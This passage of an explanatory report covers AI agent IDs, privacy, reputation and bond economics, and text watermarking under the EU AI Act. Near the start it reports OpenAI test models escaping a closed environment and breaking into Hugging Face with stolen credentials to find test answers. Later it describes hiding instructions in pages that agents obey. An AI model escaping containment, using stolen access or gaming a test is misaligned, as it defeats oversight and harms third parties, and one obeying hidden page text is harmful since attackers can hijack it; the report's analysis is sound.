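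The agents belonged to OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports OpenAI's explanation, given five days later, that models in an internal test had escaped from a closed environment and gone to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates the discovery to 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

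If the agents had carried a readable ID, Hugging Face would have known immediately whom to call, rather than four days after its announcement. But it is hard to see why they would have carried one. Hugging Face says they got in by uploading a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's own machines, where no website was checking visitors. OpenAI says they used stolen credentials. An ID attached to those credentials would have pointed to the theft victim. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that people who rely too heavily on IDs may accuse innocent users in this way.

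An A-corp would not have helped much either. Its certificate ties an action to the owner only when the agent presents it, and agents breaking into a system have no reason to present it. He and colleagues acknowledge that when an agent causes harm outside the system they designed, investigators have to rely on ordinary evidence.

IDs might have helped more if the services the agents relied on had required them. In the phone-scam example, *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that the telephone company require an ID before connecting an agent's calls. If the providers of the short-lived computing environments had done the same, Hugging Face or the police could have asked them who was responsible. But every provider would need to require IDs, since an agent could otherwise use one that didn't.

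Hadfield and colleagues cite the intrusion as a reason to introduce IDs, because a malicious operator would be harder to trace than OpenAI was. That is true, but such an operator would also be the least likely to register its agents. The case for IDs is stronger for bookings, payments and other dealings where the agent needs something from a counterparty that can refuse.

### The privacy objection

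Flanagan worries about what an agent's activity could reveal about the person it works for. A record of visits to several airline websites reveals little about someone, but an agent's instructions might reveal that they need a flight suited to a medical condition, have a limited budget, and want to attend a job interview without their employer finding out. No single business needs all of this information. But if the agent uses the same identifier everywhere, businesses can combine what they know, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people across websites.

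*IDs for AI Systems* raises further concerns. Thieves could steal the database that links IDs to customers, and governments could demand access to it. Businesses might also add information about users and rank them by risk, which could unfairly exclude some people.

One response, proposed by Hadfield and colleagues, is for an agent to use a different code with each counterparty. This helps less once the customer buys something, because an airline and a hotel, for example, will both have the traveller's name. China's system lacks even this protection, since each agent uses the same public address everywhere. An agent that books one household's appointments may also reveal whose it is through the bookings alone, according to He and colleagues.

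Another reply is to identify only the company. Meunier and Major recommend that a signing key represent a company or a role, never an individual. The travel site then learns nothing new about the customer, but it still cannot distinguish the holidaymaker from the reseller.

Flanagan points out that a service can often confirm what an agent has authority to do without learning who gave it that authority. A site could ask for proof that the customer has approved a payment of up to €600, and ask for the customer's name only when it issues the ticket. This seems the best approach for most purchases. When an agent is only reading a page of fares, the start-up's signature should be enough.

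Privacy still has drawbacks, including for people whom agents harm. Under the Chinese design, a defrauded hotel cannot find out who was responsible unless the authorities take up its case. A website that cannot recognise the person behind an agent can ban only the agent. The person can then link a new one, so the protection depends on how difficult or expensive it is to get a new identity. The Center can cut off all of a person's agents at once if an authorised government agency formally requests it. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled which agencies may ask for this or how anyone could appeal.

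### People who run their own agents

These designs are easier to use when a company runs the agent. Someone who runs an open model on a laptop has no deployer to issue an ID. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that if websites start to require IDs, such people will either lose access or have to use a company's agent instead. The paper suggests an automatic service, similar to the one Let's Encrypt runs for website security certificates, that would let people request an ID from within the software that runs their agent.

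Signing requests would expose someone who runs their own agent more than it exposes a start-up's customers. Thousands of customers may share the start-up's key, which makes each one hard to pick out, but a key that only one person uses links everything their agent does. Changing the key doesn't help, because the web address where they publish it stays the same. They would need separate codes from a registry to get the privacy that the start-up's customers already have.

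Other people would also have less reason to believe the ID's description of the agent. The start-up puts its business at risk if it misstates which model it uses, whereas the owner of a laptop can write anything. A registry can check the owner's identity much more easily than what software they run. China's system is designed for agents that run on people's own devices or cloud accounts, and it certifies only that a verified person or organisation stands behind each agent. That may be enough for a booking site that mainly wants someone to hold responsible.

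Some people will not register, but a site can still serve them within limits. If it lets each unidentified visitor hold only one seat, an individual can book a flight, while a reseller who wants forty seats has to pass as forty different visitors.

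## What a new identity should cost

An ID gives its holder a reason to behave well only if the holder would lose something by discarding it. Fees, bonds and the time it takes to win back customers can all discourage a holder from returning under a new name, but they burden honest newcomers to very different degrees.

### Why people distrust newcomers when names are free

The problem is older than AI agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who joined an online support group with an invented eating disorder. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she joined another. Groups that have met someone like this become wary of every newcomer, including people who really are ill.

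In their model, strangers meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the other with −1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves for good, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up each name's past actions. If players have to keep their names, they can cheat anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperate with the rest, which is enough to keep almost everyone honest. If new names are free, this strategy stops working because a cheater can come back as a newcomer.

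Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it because they will soon be veterans themselves. A veteran who cheats another veteran and then changes names has to pay the dues again. The average payoff per round is

1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 when names are permanent. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the loss is about 5%, and if a fifth leave, it is about 11%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. Dues take milder forms in practice. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods. But the cost is higher wherever newcomers are common, as they would be in a market full of short-lived agents.

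### Entry fees and names that nobody can replace

A website could charge for each new name instead. This has the same effect as dues, and the money isn't wasted, because the site can share it out or spend it. But one fee has to suit everybody. Friedman and Resnick consider a case where money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee has to be about 111 to stop a rich player from cheating. A poor player expects to gain only about 10 from an entire stay, so never joins. Among AI agents, a well-funded fraud operation could be the rich player, and a student with one home-made agent could be the poor one.

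Friedman and Resnick prefer a free name that its holder cannot replace. An issuer checks who each applicant is and gives each person one name per "arena", such as a marketplace or a group of forums. Replaceable names remain available, but others distrust anyone who uses one, since an honest person could have had a permanent one for free. Almost everyone then cooperates, and the poor can take part.

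The issuer doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. It can use a blind signature, a cryptographic method that Friedman and Resnick compare to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature is copied onto a letter the signer never reads. The personhood credentials described earlier have a similar limit of one per person.

As with those credentials, somebody has to check identities, and a cheat may borrow someone else's identity. A larger arena, such as one name for all travel sites, would make a bad record harder to escape but bring back the privacy problem of using a single identifier everywhere.

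### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

In Friedman and Resnick's model, the gain from cheating is always 1. But an agent with a good reputation attracts more business and can steal more. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep serving customers or betray them once, take what they have entrusted to it and start again.

They describe reputation by two numbers between 0 and 1. The level F is how well customers rate the agent, and the maturity M is how much evidence supports the rating. In their numerical work, they set the volume of business v to √(F × M). An agent with a level and maturity of 0.9 gets 0.9 units of business, while one with the same level but a maturity of 0.04 gets 0.19.

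In each period the agent compares these payoffs:

Honest work: fv − aκv − c(q)

Betrayal: (θ − κ)v − R

Here f is the fee the agent earns per unit of business, θ is the share of that business it could steal, and κ is the bond, also as a share of business. The variable a is the cost of tying up each unit of money in the bond, c(q) is the cost of doing work of quality q, and R is the direct cost of returning to the market. Gatta and colleagues set f at 0.06, θ at 0.7 and R at 0.05. A betrayer restarts with F and M at 0.01, which gives it a hundredth of the maximum business.

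The agent also thinks about future income, which it multiplies by a discount factor β for each period it has to wait. If reputations change slowly, a better reputation makes betrayal more tempting when

(θ − κ)(1 − β) > f − aκ

Without a bond, this means θ is greater than f/(1 − β), the value of earning the fee on one unit of business forever. If β is 0.9, those fees are worth 0.6 and the agent could steal 0.7, so temptation rises with reputation. In the limiting case where reputations barely change, their formula implies that honest work pays better up to about 45% of the maximum business and betrayal pays better above that, so the agents with the best reputations are the most likely to cheat. If β is 0.95, the fees are worth 1.2 and honest work always pays better. Gatta and colleagues note that β is higher for agents whose customers come more often.

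With β at 0.9 and a at 0.03, a bond of about 8% of the agent's business would deter betrayal in this limiting case, whatever the agent's reputation. The bond can be this small because an agent that starts over here never rebuilds its reputation. A more cautious market could require a bond large enough that theft gains no more than one period's honest fees. Ignoring the cost of good work, that bond would be about 61% of the agent's business. Tying up the smaller bond would cost an honest agent 4% of its fee income, and the larger one 30%.

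Gatta and colleagues show that a larger bond also leads honest agents to put less effort into their work, because extra business earns them less. They therefore recommend the smallest bond that prevents betrayal. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger bond can make betrayal more tempting to a busy agent. In the limiting case, this temptation never makes an honest agent cheat, as long as honest work stays profitable after paying for the bond.

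In computer solutions of the full model, larger bonds and more patient agents generally narrowed the range of reputations at which betrayal is profitable. Forcing a betrayer to start again generally worked better than letting it keep its old name with a worse rating, because a long record continues to attract business. The simple formula became less accurate as reputations changed faster. All the inputs are assumptions, so the percentages show how the costs interact but not what a real market should charge.

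### How much to add, and who bears it

Suppose that an established agent earns €10 a month more than a new one, that a new identity takes six months to regain this income, and that the monthly discount factor is 0.95. By starting again, the agent loses

10 × (1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>)/(1 − 0.95) ≈ €53

A betrayal worth €100 is therefore profitable unless something adds at least €47 to the cost. The same threshold applies to an agent that plans to rebuild its name and betray its customers again, provided it pays the €47 each time.

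| Months to regain the income | Loss from starting again | Extra cost needed to deter a €100 betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 | €90 |
| 3 | €29 | €71 |
| 6 | €53 | €47 |
| 12 | €92 | €8 |
| 14 | €102 | None |

The site could add the missing €47 in several ways, which cost a betrayer about the same but treat honest newcomers very differently.

| Remedy | What an honest newcomer bears | What the remedy needs |
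|---|---|---|
| Entry fee of €47 | €47, which it never gets back | Someone to collect the fee |
| Bond of €47 | About €5.60 a year if money costs 1% a month | Someone to judge whether a betrayal took place |
| Fine of €47 on the principal | Nothing, unless it gets the blame by mistake | A principal whom the site can trace and who can pay |
| Making newcomers wait 14 months for full trust instead of 6 | About €50 in lost income | Counterparties who all hold back |

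Making newcomers wait costs them slightly more than the fee does, and nobody receives what they lose, though the wait looks free to the site. The bond is much cheaper for a newcomer with savings or a good bank. One that has to borrow at 5% a month would pay about €28 a year, and if it planned to stay for two years, it would be better off with the fee.

A site can also limit how much an agent could steal. If the site never lets an established agent hold more than €50 of customers' money, the €53 it would lose by starting again is enough to deter theft. A newcomer has no reputation to lose, so the site should let it hold little more than the value of its bond.

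### Deciding when an agent forfeits its bond

Friedman and Resnick saw an advantage in fees because nobody has to rule on who misbehaved. With a bond, someone has to decide whether the agent forfeits it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that agents post a bond before they accept high-consequence tasks. An agent would forfeit the bond to the victim or to an insurance pool if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

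*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system in which the company that provides the agent puts up a deposit. The company registers promises that a program can check, such as a promise to email only people on a list. Software records what the agent does, and later changes to the record can be detected. A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a claim and posts a bond, and an independent verifier examines the record. The user receives a payout from the company's deposit if the claim succeeds and loses the bond to the company if it fails. A company that doesn't produce a matching record within three days loses automatically.

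In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system caught 63.6% of the runs in which an agent broke a rule. This rose to 79.8% when agents kept more structured records. If the booking agent's violations were caught at the same rates, its bond would have to rise from €47 to about €74, or to about €59 with the more structured records.

The system also wrongly found violations in about 7% of cases. A user who filed a claim after every honest job could expect to win €74 about once in fifteen claims, so the user's own bond would have to be a little over €5 to make this unprofitable. The method works only for promises that leave no room for interpretation.

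A single deposit backs all of a company's customers, and in Hua and colleagues' illustration it covers ten payouts. A company that betrayed a thousand customers on the same day would lose only that deposit, so a fixed amount gives little protection against large-scale fraud. The deposit has to grow with the total the agent could take, as it does in Gatta and colleagues' model.

### A registry with free names and no bond

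In Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed public registries where any agent can get an identity and collect ratings from its clients. The registries opened in January 2026 and run on blockchains, which are shared records that no single organisation controls. Anyone can register without a deposit. *ERC-8004* acknowledges that one party can still create many identities to inflate the ratings of fake agents, known as a Sybil attack. It leaves penalties to separate systems for validating an agent's work.

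Those systems were not yet in place when Xiong, Li and colleagues studied the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026). They counted more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description and listed a service. Reviewers can rate an agent without paying a deposit or having dealt with it before. Faking or ruining a reputation cost a median of 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single extreme rating could have cut the average to zero. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups.

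In the booking example, if an agent can fake six months of good ratings for a few cents and customers believe them, starting again costs almost nothing, and the bond needed to deter a €100 betrayal rises from €47 to nearly €100. An agent's identity in these registries is also a token that its owner can sell, so a cheat could buy an established name from someone leaving the market. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that an agent that pays others based on their scores could lose any amount, because the registry doesn't limit how much the agent puts at risk.

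### Copied and altered agents

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation doesn't suit AI agents even when identities are expensive. An operator can replace the model, instructions, tools or memory behind a name while the ratings stay the same. Someone else can copy a trusted agent, alter it and run the copy under another name. The agent also learns nothing lasting from punishment, because its model doesn't change during use and its memory is easy to wipe. The paper accepts that large deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable, but they would solve none of these problems.

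The objection is strongest where people use ratings to predict behaviour. Two hundred smooth bookings are little help in predicting what an agent will do if its model changed yesterday. The objection is weaker where the aim is to give someone a reason to behave well, because that is usually a person or a company. If the start-up stands to lose €53, it has a reason to choose a reliable model, whether or not the model can learn from punishment. This is the case for attaching identity to the principal, or to the deployer when its software is at fault. If identity were always attached to the deployer, a start-up could lose its good reputation because one customer used its agent to hold forty seats for resale.

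Hu and colleagues agree that holding the operator responsible works for today's commercial services. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, since the person at the end of the chain may take the blame for something they could not control. Some agents may eventually have no person responsible for them. A bond would still help the victims of such an agent, because the money is already set aside, but it would deter the agent only if whatever controls it wants the money back.

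Attaching identity to the principal also means that it loses more when one of its copies betrays a customer. Suppose a principal runs 100 copies of the established agent. If each copy has its own name, a betrayal by one gains €100 and loses €53. If they share the principal's name, the same betrayal loses €5,300. But if all 100 betray their customers at once, they gain €10,000, and the shared name deters them no better than separate names would. An honest principal could also suffer the larger loss if an attacker hijacks one copy, so a site should check what happened before it punishes the rest. If the principal is a company whose owner can easily form another, the limit on new names has to apply to the owner.

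Hu and colleagues favour dealing with altered agents by tying each identity cryptographically to the agent's exact configuration. Any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. This would stop an operator from secretly swapping in a worse system, but it would also penalise operators for routine improvements. In the booking example, a start-up that updated its model every five months would never regain its full income. An ID that kept the old ratings and showed the date of the last change would let a hotel decide how much weight to give them.

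## Disclosing that content came from an AI

A hotel can use an agent ID to identify the agent it is dealing with, but the ID is lost when someone copies the agent's words into another message. A watermark is a pattern in the words, so it is copied with them. Adding one costs a model developer very little. But the pattern is weak in short or edited text, few people can check for it yet, and users who dislike it can often switch to a model without one.

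### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes two ways to hide a pattern in these draws.

One way to mark AI-generated text is to change the probabilities of the tokens the model can choose next. The software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into two groups, for example equal halves, and makes the model somewhat more likely to choose tokens from the marked group. The division changes at every step, so readers see no pattern. A detector with the same key can recreate each division and count the marked tokens.

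Take a passage of 200 tokens. Without a watermark, each token has an even chance of being marked, so the detector expects 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. If it finds 130, the score is

z = (130 − 100)/7.1 ≈ 4.2

The count is 4.2 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. Fewer than one in 50,000 passages without the watermark would score this high. The calculation treats each token as independent evidence, so repeated stock phrases, as in booking confirmations, can make a false alarm more likely.

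The other way leaves the probabilities unchanged and replaces the random numbers used for each draw with numbers derived from the key. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows pi can recognise the sequence.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic has adapted for Claude, chooses tokens through a tournament. The model draws several candidate tokens, the key gives each a score, and higher-scoring candidates advance until one is left. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a passage. In its standard setting, the tournament doesn't change the probability of any single response, though repeated answers to the same question become more alike. OpenAI's method, textGrain, keeps more randomness in word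 choice to reduce this repetition. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) shows that the extra randomness also weakens the signal.

### Watermarks and signed metadata

Images and other files can also carry signed metadata that records which tool made them. The main standard is C2PA, discussed earlier as a model for agent IDs. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature without relying on statistics. But taking a screenshot or changing the file's format can remove the metadata, and text pasted into an email has no file to attach it to.

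Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that a signature should fail if anyone alters the content, while a watermark should survive some alteration. Suppose the booking agent emails the hotel to say that its customer will pay on arrival, and someone changes the email to say that the customer has already paid. If the email is long enough, the watermark would probably survive, even though the AI never said the customer had paid. An agent that needs to show exactly what it said should sign the message.

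Missing metadata is also hard to interpret. A site could treat files without it as suspicious, but Susser and colleagues note that honest people would then have to attach credentials to everything they made themselves. People face the same burden when they have to prove they are human.

In one very small test, watermarks survived ordinary changes much better in images and video than in text and audio. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, generated five samples of each medium and altered each sample in two ways, such as paraphrasing a text or compressing an image. Detectors still found the watermark in 19 of the 20 altered images and videos, but in only one of the 20 altered texts and audio clips.

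### Length, editing and false alarms

A detector reports a watermark when a text's score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more marked text, especially when the text is short. The table gives approximate figures for the example above, in which 65% of the AI's tokens are marked.

| Length in tokens | Marked tokens | z-score | Caught if 1 in 100 unmarked passages raises a false alarm | Caught if 1 in a million does |
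|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 | 33% | Under 1% |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 76% | 3% |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 98% | 30% |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | Over 99% | 90% |

Current systems have a weaker signal than this. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models at the same false-alarm rate and caught 39% of passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. These results don't show which method is better, because the models, texts and detectors all differed.

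Two hundred tokens is about 150 words. A request for a late check-in might take 60 words, so a detector would probably miss it. There is even less to detect in the rest of an agent's work, since an agent entering a date or a number of guests in a booking form has no choice of words.

Code has a similar problem, because choosing a different token often breaks the program. The detector that Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday used could barely separate watermarked code from unwatermarked code. Given one sample of each, it would have scored the watermarked one higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

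Editing weakens a watermark out of proportion to the number of words changed. If each division of the vocabulary depends on the four preceding tokens, a token helps the detector only when it and those four are all unchanged. Replacing a quarter of the tokens at random leaves only 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or about 24%, of them useful to the detector, and the score falls from 4.2 to about 1.0. In OpenAI's own tests, its detector found only 17% of watermarks after someone had changed a quarter of the words.

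False alarms matter most when watermarked text is rare. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a platform that scans a million documents, of which 1,000 carry a watermark. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That means it flags 900 watermarked documents and 999 unmarked ones, so fewer than half of its alarms are correct. False alarms may be less of a problem for a hotel. If 40 of every 100 emails are written by AI and watermarked, and the detector catches 80% of those with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 98% of its alarms are correct.

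That figure assumes a single detector. Each company that watermarks text uses its own keys, and there is no shared way to check for every company's watermark. A clerk who ran ten detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would wrongly flag almost 10% of unmarked emails.

### What a watermark says about the writer

A correct detection still doesn't show that an AI agent sent the message. A guest might write an email to the hotel in Portuguese and ask Claude to translate it into English. Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the email carries a watermark just as an agent's email would. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that text can carry the mark even when Claude only proofread, translated or summarised it, though light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected.

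People who write in a second language are likely to trigger detectors more often than native speakers, so they could suffer the disclosure penalty even when the ideas and the request are their own. OpenAI raised this concern in 2024 as a reason not to release its watermark.

The watermark also gives less information than an agent ID about who is responsible. It can link the email to Claude, but not to the start-up that runs the agent or to the customer who wants the room. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user.

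### The cost of quality and computing

The evidence suggests that a hidden watermark doesn't make prose worse, though users often assume it must. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday had two models answer 500 questions with and without the watermark, then again without it using different random numbers. The watermark changed a standard measure of how predictable the text was by 0.3%, too little to distinguish from chance. An AI judge that wasn't told which answers were watermarked showed almost no preference. Google had earlier compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, with and without a watermark, and found no difference.

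The results for code are less clear. On 364 programming problems, one model did equally well with the watermark, while the other solved 60.7% with it and 63.8% without it, a difference that could matter to a programmer. A company could avoid this loss by switching the watermark off where the model has little choice of words. This would hardly reduce detection, because the watermark is difficult to detect in code anyway.

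Watermarking also takes little computing. Anthropic says that its watermark adds no tokens, has a negligible effect on speed and doesn't change the price. The larger expense comes afterwards, when a company has to keep its keys secret, run a detector, decide who may use it and deal with people who say they were wrongly accused. Phan and colleagues add that a company that replaces its keys has to keep the old ones, along with the software that splits text into tokens, to check older text.

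### Why companies held back

A watermark often helps other people more than it helps the company's customers. A teacher, an editor or a hotel clerk benefits from knowing that an AI wrote something, while the customer who had it written may prefer that they didn't know. The company pays for the watermark and risks losing that customer to a rival.

Suppose an AI company would spend €1 a year per user on the keys and detector needed to watermark its text. If its only rival didn't add a watermark, the company would also lose business worth €5 per user to that rival. Readers would gain €8 per user from being able to recognise the text, but the company would lose €6 and receive none of the €8, so it wouldn't add the watermark. The rival would gain the €5, so the net cost to society would be only €1. If both companies had to add watermarks, neither would lose customers to the other, and readers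 would gain far more than the companies spent. The net gain would be less than €7 per user, though, because some writers would lose work or goodwill when readers found out they had used AI.

OpenAI's history fits this account. According to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, a watermark for ChatGPT's text and a working detector had existed for about a year by August 2024, but OpenAI was divided internally over releasing them. It worried about losing business, because some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark, but it also worried about false alarms.

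*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) found that only 38% of the image generators it examined had adequate watermarking and only 18% adequately labelled deepfakes, before companies had to do either. Technical difficulty doesn't explain most of this shortfall, because watermarks work much better in images than in text.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute the slow adoption of watermarks to the conflicting interests of AI companies, platforms and users. They name three barriers: fear of losing to competitors, the question of who should control the detector, and disputes over attribution. They think watermarks will spread faster in narrow settings where somebody already wants them. For example, a company has its own reasons to mark a model that others might copy, and a developer may want to keep AI text out of its training data.

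One proposal is for the person who needs the watermark to ask for it. For example, a conference organiser hides an instruction in a paper sent out for review. If a reviewer breaks the rules by giving the paper to an AI, the AI follows the instruction and leaves a detectable pattern in the review. The organiser gets a way to catch cheating, other users are unaffected, and the AI company only has to let its model follow instructions.

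A hotel could try this by hiding a similar instruction on its booking page. But an agent that obeys hidden text is easy to hijack, so developers have good reason to train agents to ignore such text. The proposal would be safer if agents obeyed only a fixed, harmless request for a watermark. Companies would have to agree on that request first.

### The duty to mark content in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form and to make the content detectable as AI-generated. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Under an amendment that took effect on 27 July, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). That grace period, which is now over, did not apply to the rest of Article 50, as the Slovenian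 regulator AKOS explains.

A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Providers don't have to mark content they generated and made available before August.

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June that describes how to comply. The Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* says that a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the law, and may get more requests for information. The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small and recent companies. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

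The law requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems as far as is technically feasible, but it sets no minimum success rate for detectors. The code doesn't list any single method as sufficient, because none yet has all four qualities. Very short text is exempt, according to Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Many of the messages that agents send may therefore fall outside the duty.

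Rules elsewhere are weaker for text. California's transparency law covers images, video and audio but not text, and the United States has no federal duty to disclose AI-generated content, according to the policy institute CEPA.

### What the companies did

Google began watermarking text in Gemini's consumer products in 2024. Anthropic announced in August that Claude models released from 2 August would watermark all their text worldwide, and that users could not turn the watermark off. It said it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It has since added the watermark to many older models. In six of these, including Claude Opus 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

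OpenAI acted later and more narrowly. On 5 October it said it would add a watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Developers who build on its models can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). A month later TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that writes about AI, could not confirm that the watermark had reached ChatGPT's users.

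| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Who can check text for it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Text from Gemini's consumer products | Applicants whom Google approves |
| Anthropic | All text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible bodies such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and some businesses |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, plus text from developers who turn it on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

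This difference matters because many start-ups build their agents on another company's model. A travel assistant that runs on a supported Claude model sends watermarked emails whether or not the start-up wants them. If the assistant used OpenAI's models, the start-up would have to decide whether to watermark them, the same choice OpenAI faced in 2024. It would also have its own legal duty to consider if it serves customers in the EU.

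The hotel clerk can't use any of these detectors. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the code generally requires companies to provide detection for free, though smaller ones may charge when it is expensive to run. But another law firm, PLMJ, says the code restricts less reliable tools, including detectors for watermarks in free-form text, to specialists. Anthropic and OpenAI let anyone check the marks in images and other supported files.

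Companies have good reasons to restrict access to watermark detectors. A public detector would help people remove a watermark, since they could keep editing the text until the detector stopped flagging it. It would also let them forge one, perhaps to make someone's own writing look like AI output. And untrained users might treat a false positive as proof. The drawback is that companies now watermark a great deal of text for readers who can't check for the watermark.

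### How users reacted

Anthropic's announcement drew thousands of people into online arguments. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday group the complaints into four claims: that the watermark makes the output worse, that it secretly identifies users, that it is useless because anyone can remove it, and that nobody can escape it. The last two contradict each other. A tool that promised to remove the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars within a week on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although nobody had published evidence that the tool worked.

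The business press reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions, but this is weak evidence that people switched, because the reports don't show how many left, whether the watermark was the main reason, or where they went. Gemini already had a watermark, while ChatGPT's text had none until at least October and still has none by default outside the EU. If many users had wanted to avoid watermarks, ChatGPT should have gained customers from Claude, especially outside the EU. Neither company has published figures showing this.

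Users may also have had little reason to leave, because the person reading the email can rarely detect a watermark at present. If detectors become widely available, the disclosure penalty will rise and more users may look for an unmarked model. So the quiet months since August are a poor guide to what a fully public system would cost the companies.

Some of the distrust is reasonable. Anthropic says that the watermark can't identify anyone, but outsiders can't confirm this. A company could secretly give each customer a different key and learn who had generated a text by seeing which key matched. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday point out that no test of the output could distinguish separate keys from a single shared one. Only an auditor with access to the keys could tell which the company was using.

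### Standards and audits

A company can comply with a vague duty to disclose by adding a weak watermark, and get credit for being responsible while its customers face little risk of detection. The Next Web (2026) observed in August that Anthropic had not published its detector's false-alarm rate or the share of marked text the detector misses. OpenAI has published some figures from tests it chose itself.

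Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday argue that regulators should require each provider to show that its detector catches a minimum share of marked content at a fixed false-alarm rate, after a standard set of edits. Accredited laboratories would confirm the result, as they already do for encryption products, and providers that failed the test or refused to take it could be fined. In their sample scorecard, the top score for detection requires catching at least 95% of marked content with a false-alarm rate of 1%. OpenAI's detector reached about that level for unedited psychology passages of 400 tokens, but not for passages of 200 tokens.

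They also propose a way to divide the cost. Every provider would submit its system to a shared set of tests and publish the results. Only sensitive uses, such as elections and education, would need a full audit, and the deployer would pay for it. The developer of a free model would not have to pay to audit every product that others built with it.

Auditors would need to test the systems people use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the standard laboratory test for years, until outside researchers measured their emissions on the road. In the same way, a company could submit a strong watermark for testing and run a weaker one in its products. Comparing text from the live product with and without the watermark would help expose this, and Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday say that companies could easily produce both versions by changing one setting.

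One drawback of the proposal is that audits are harder for small companies to afford. Another is that a watermark that survives heavy editing would also be useful for surveillance, so Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday would certify only keys that belong to a provider or a model, never to a user. A numerical standard could also be too strict for text watermarks to meet. In theory, an attacker who can judge the quality of a text and keep rewriting it can remove any watermark that leaves the quality intact. The standard would therefore have to specify ordinary edits that a watermark must survive, such as changing a tenth of the words, and determined users would still be able to remove it.

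### Measuring AI text in bulk

Susser and colleagues suggest using watermarks to measure AI text in aggregate instead of judging individual texts. They compare this to testing wastewater, which shows how far a disease has spread in a town without diagnosing anyone. A scientific publisher, for instance, could track how much of the text it receives comes from AI.

The arithmetic is simple if the detector's error rates are known. Suppose a travel site scans 10,000 hotel reviews with a detector that catches 80% of marked text and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If it flags 17% of the reviews, the share with a watermark is about

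(17% − 1%)/(80% − 1%) ≈ 20%

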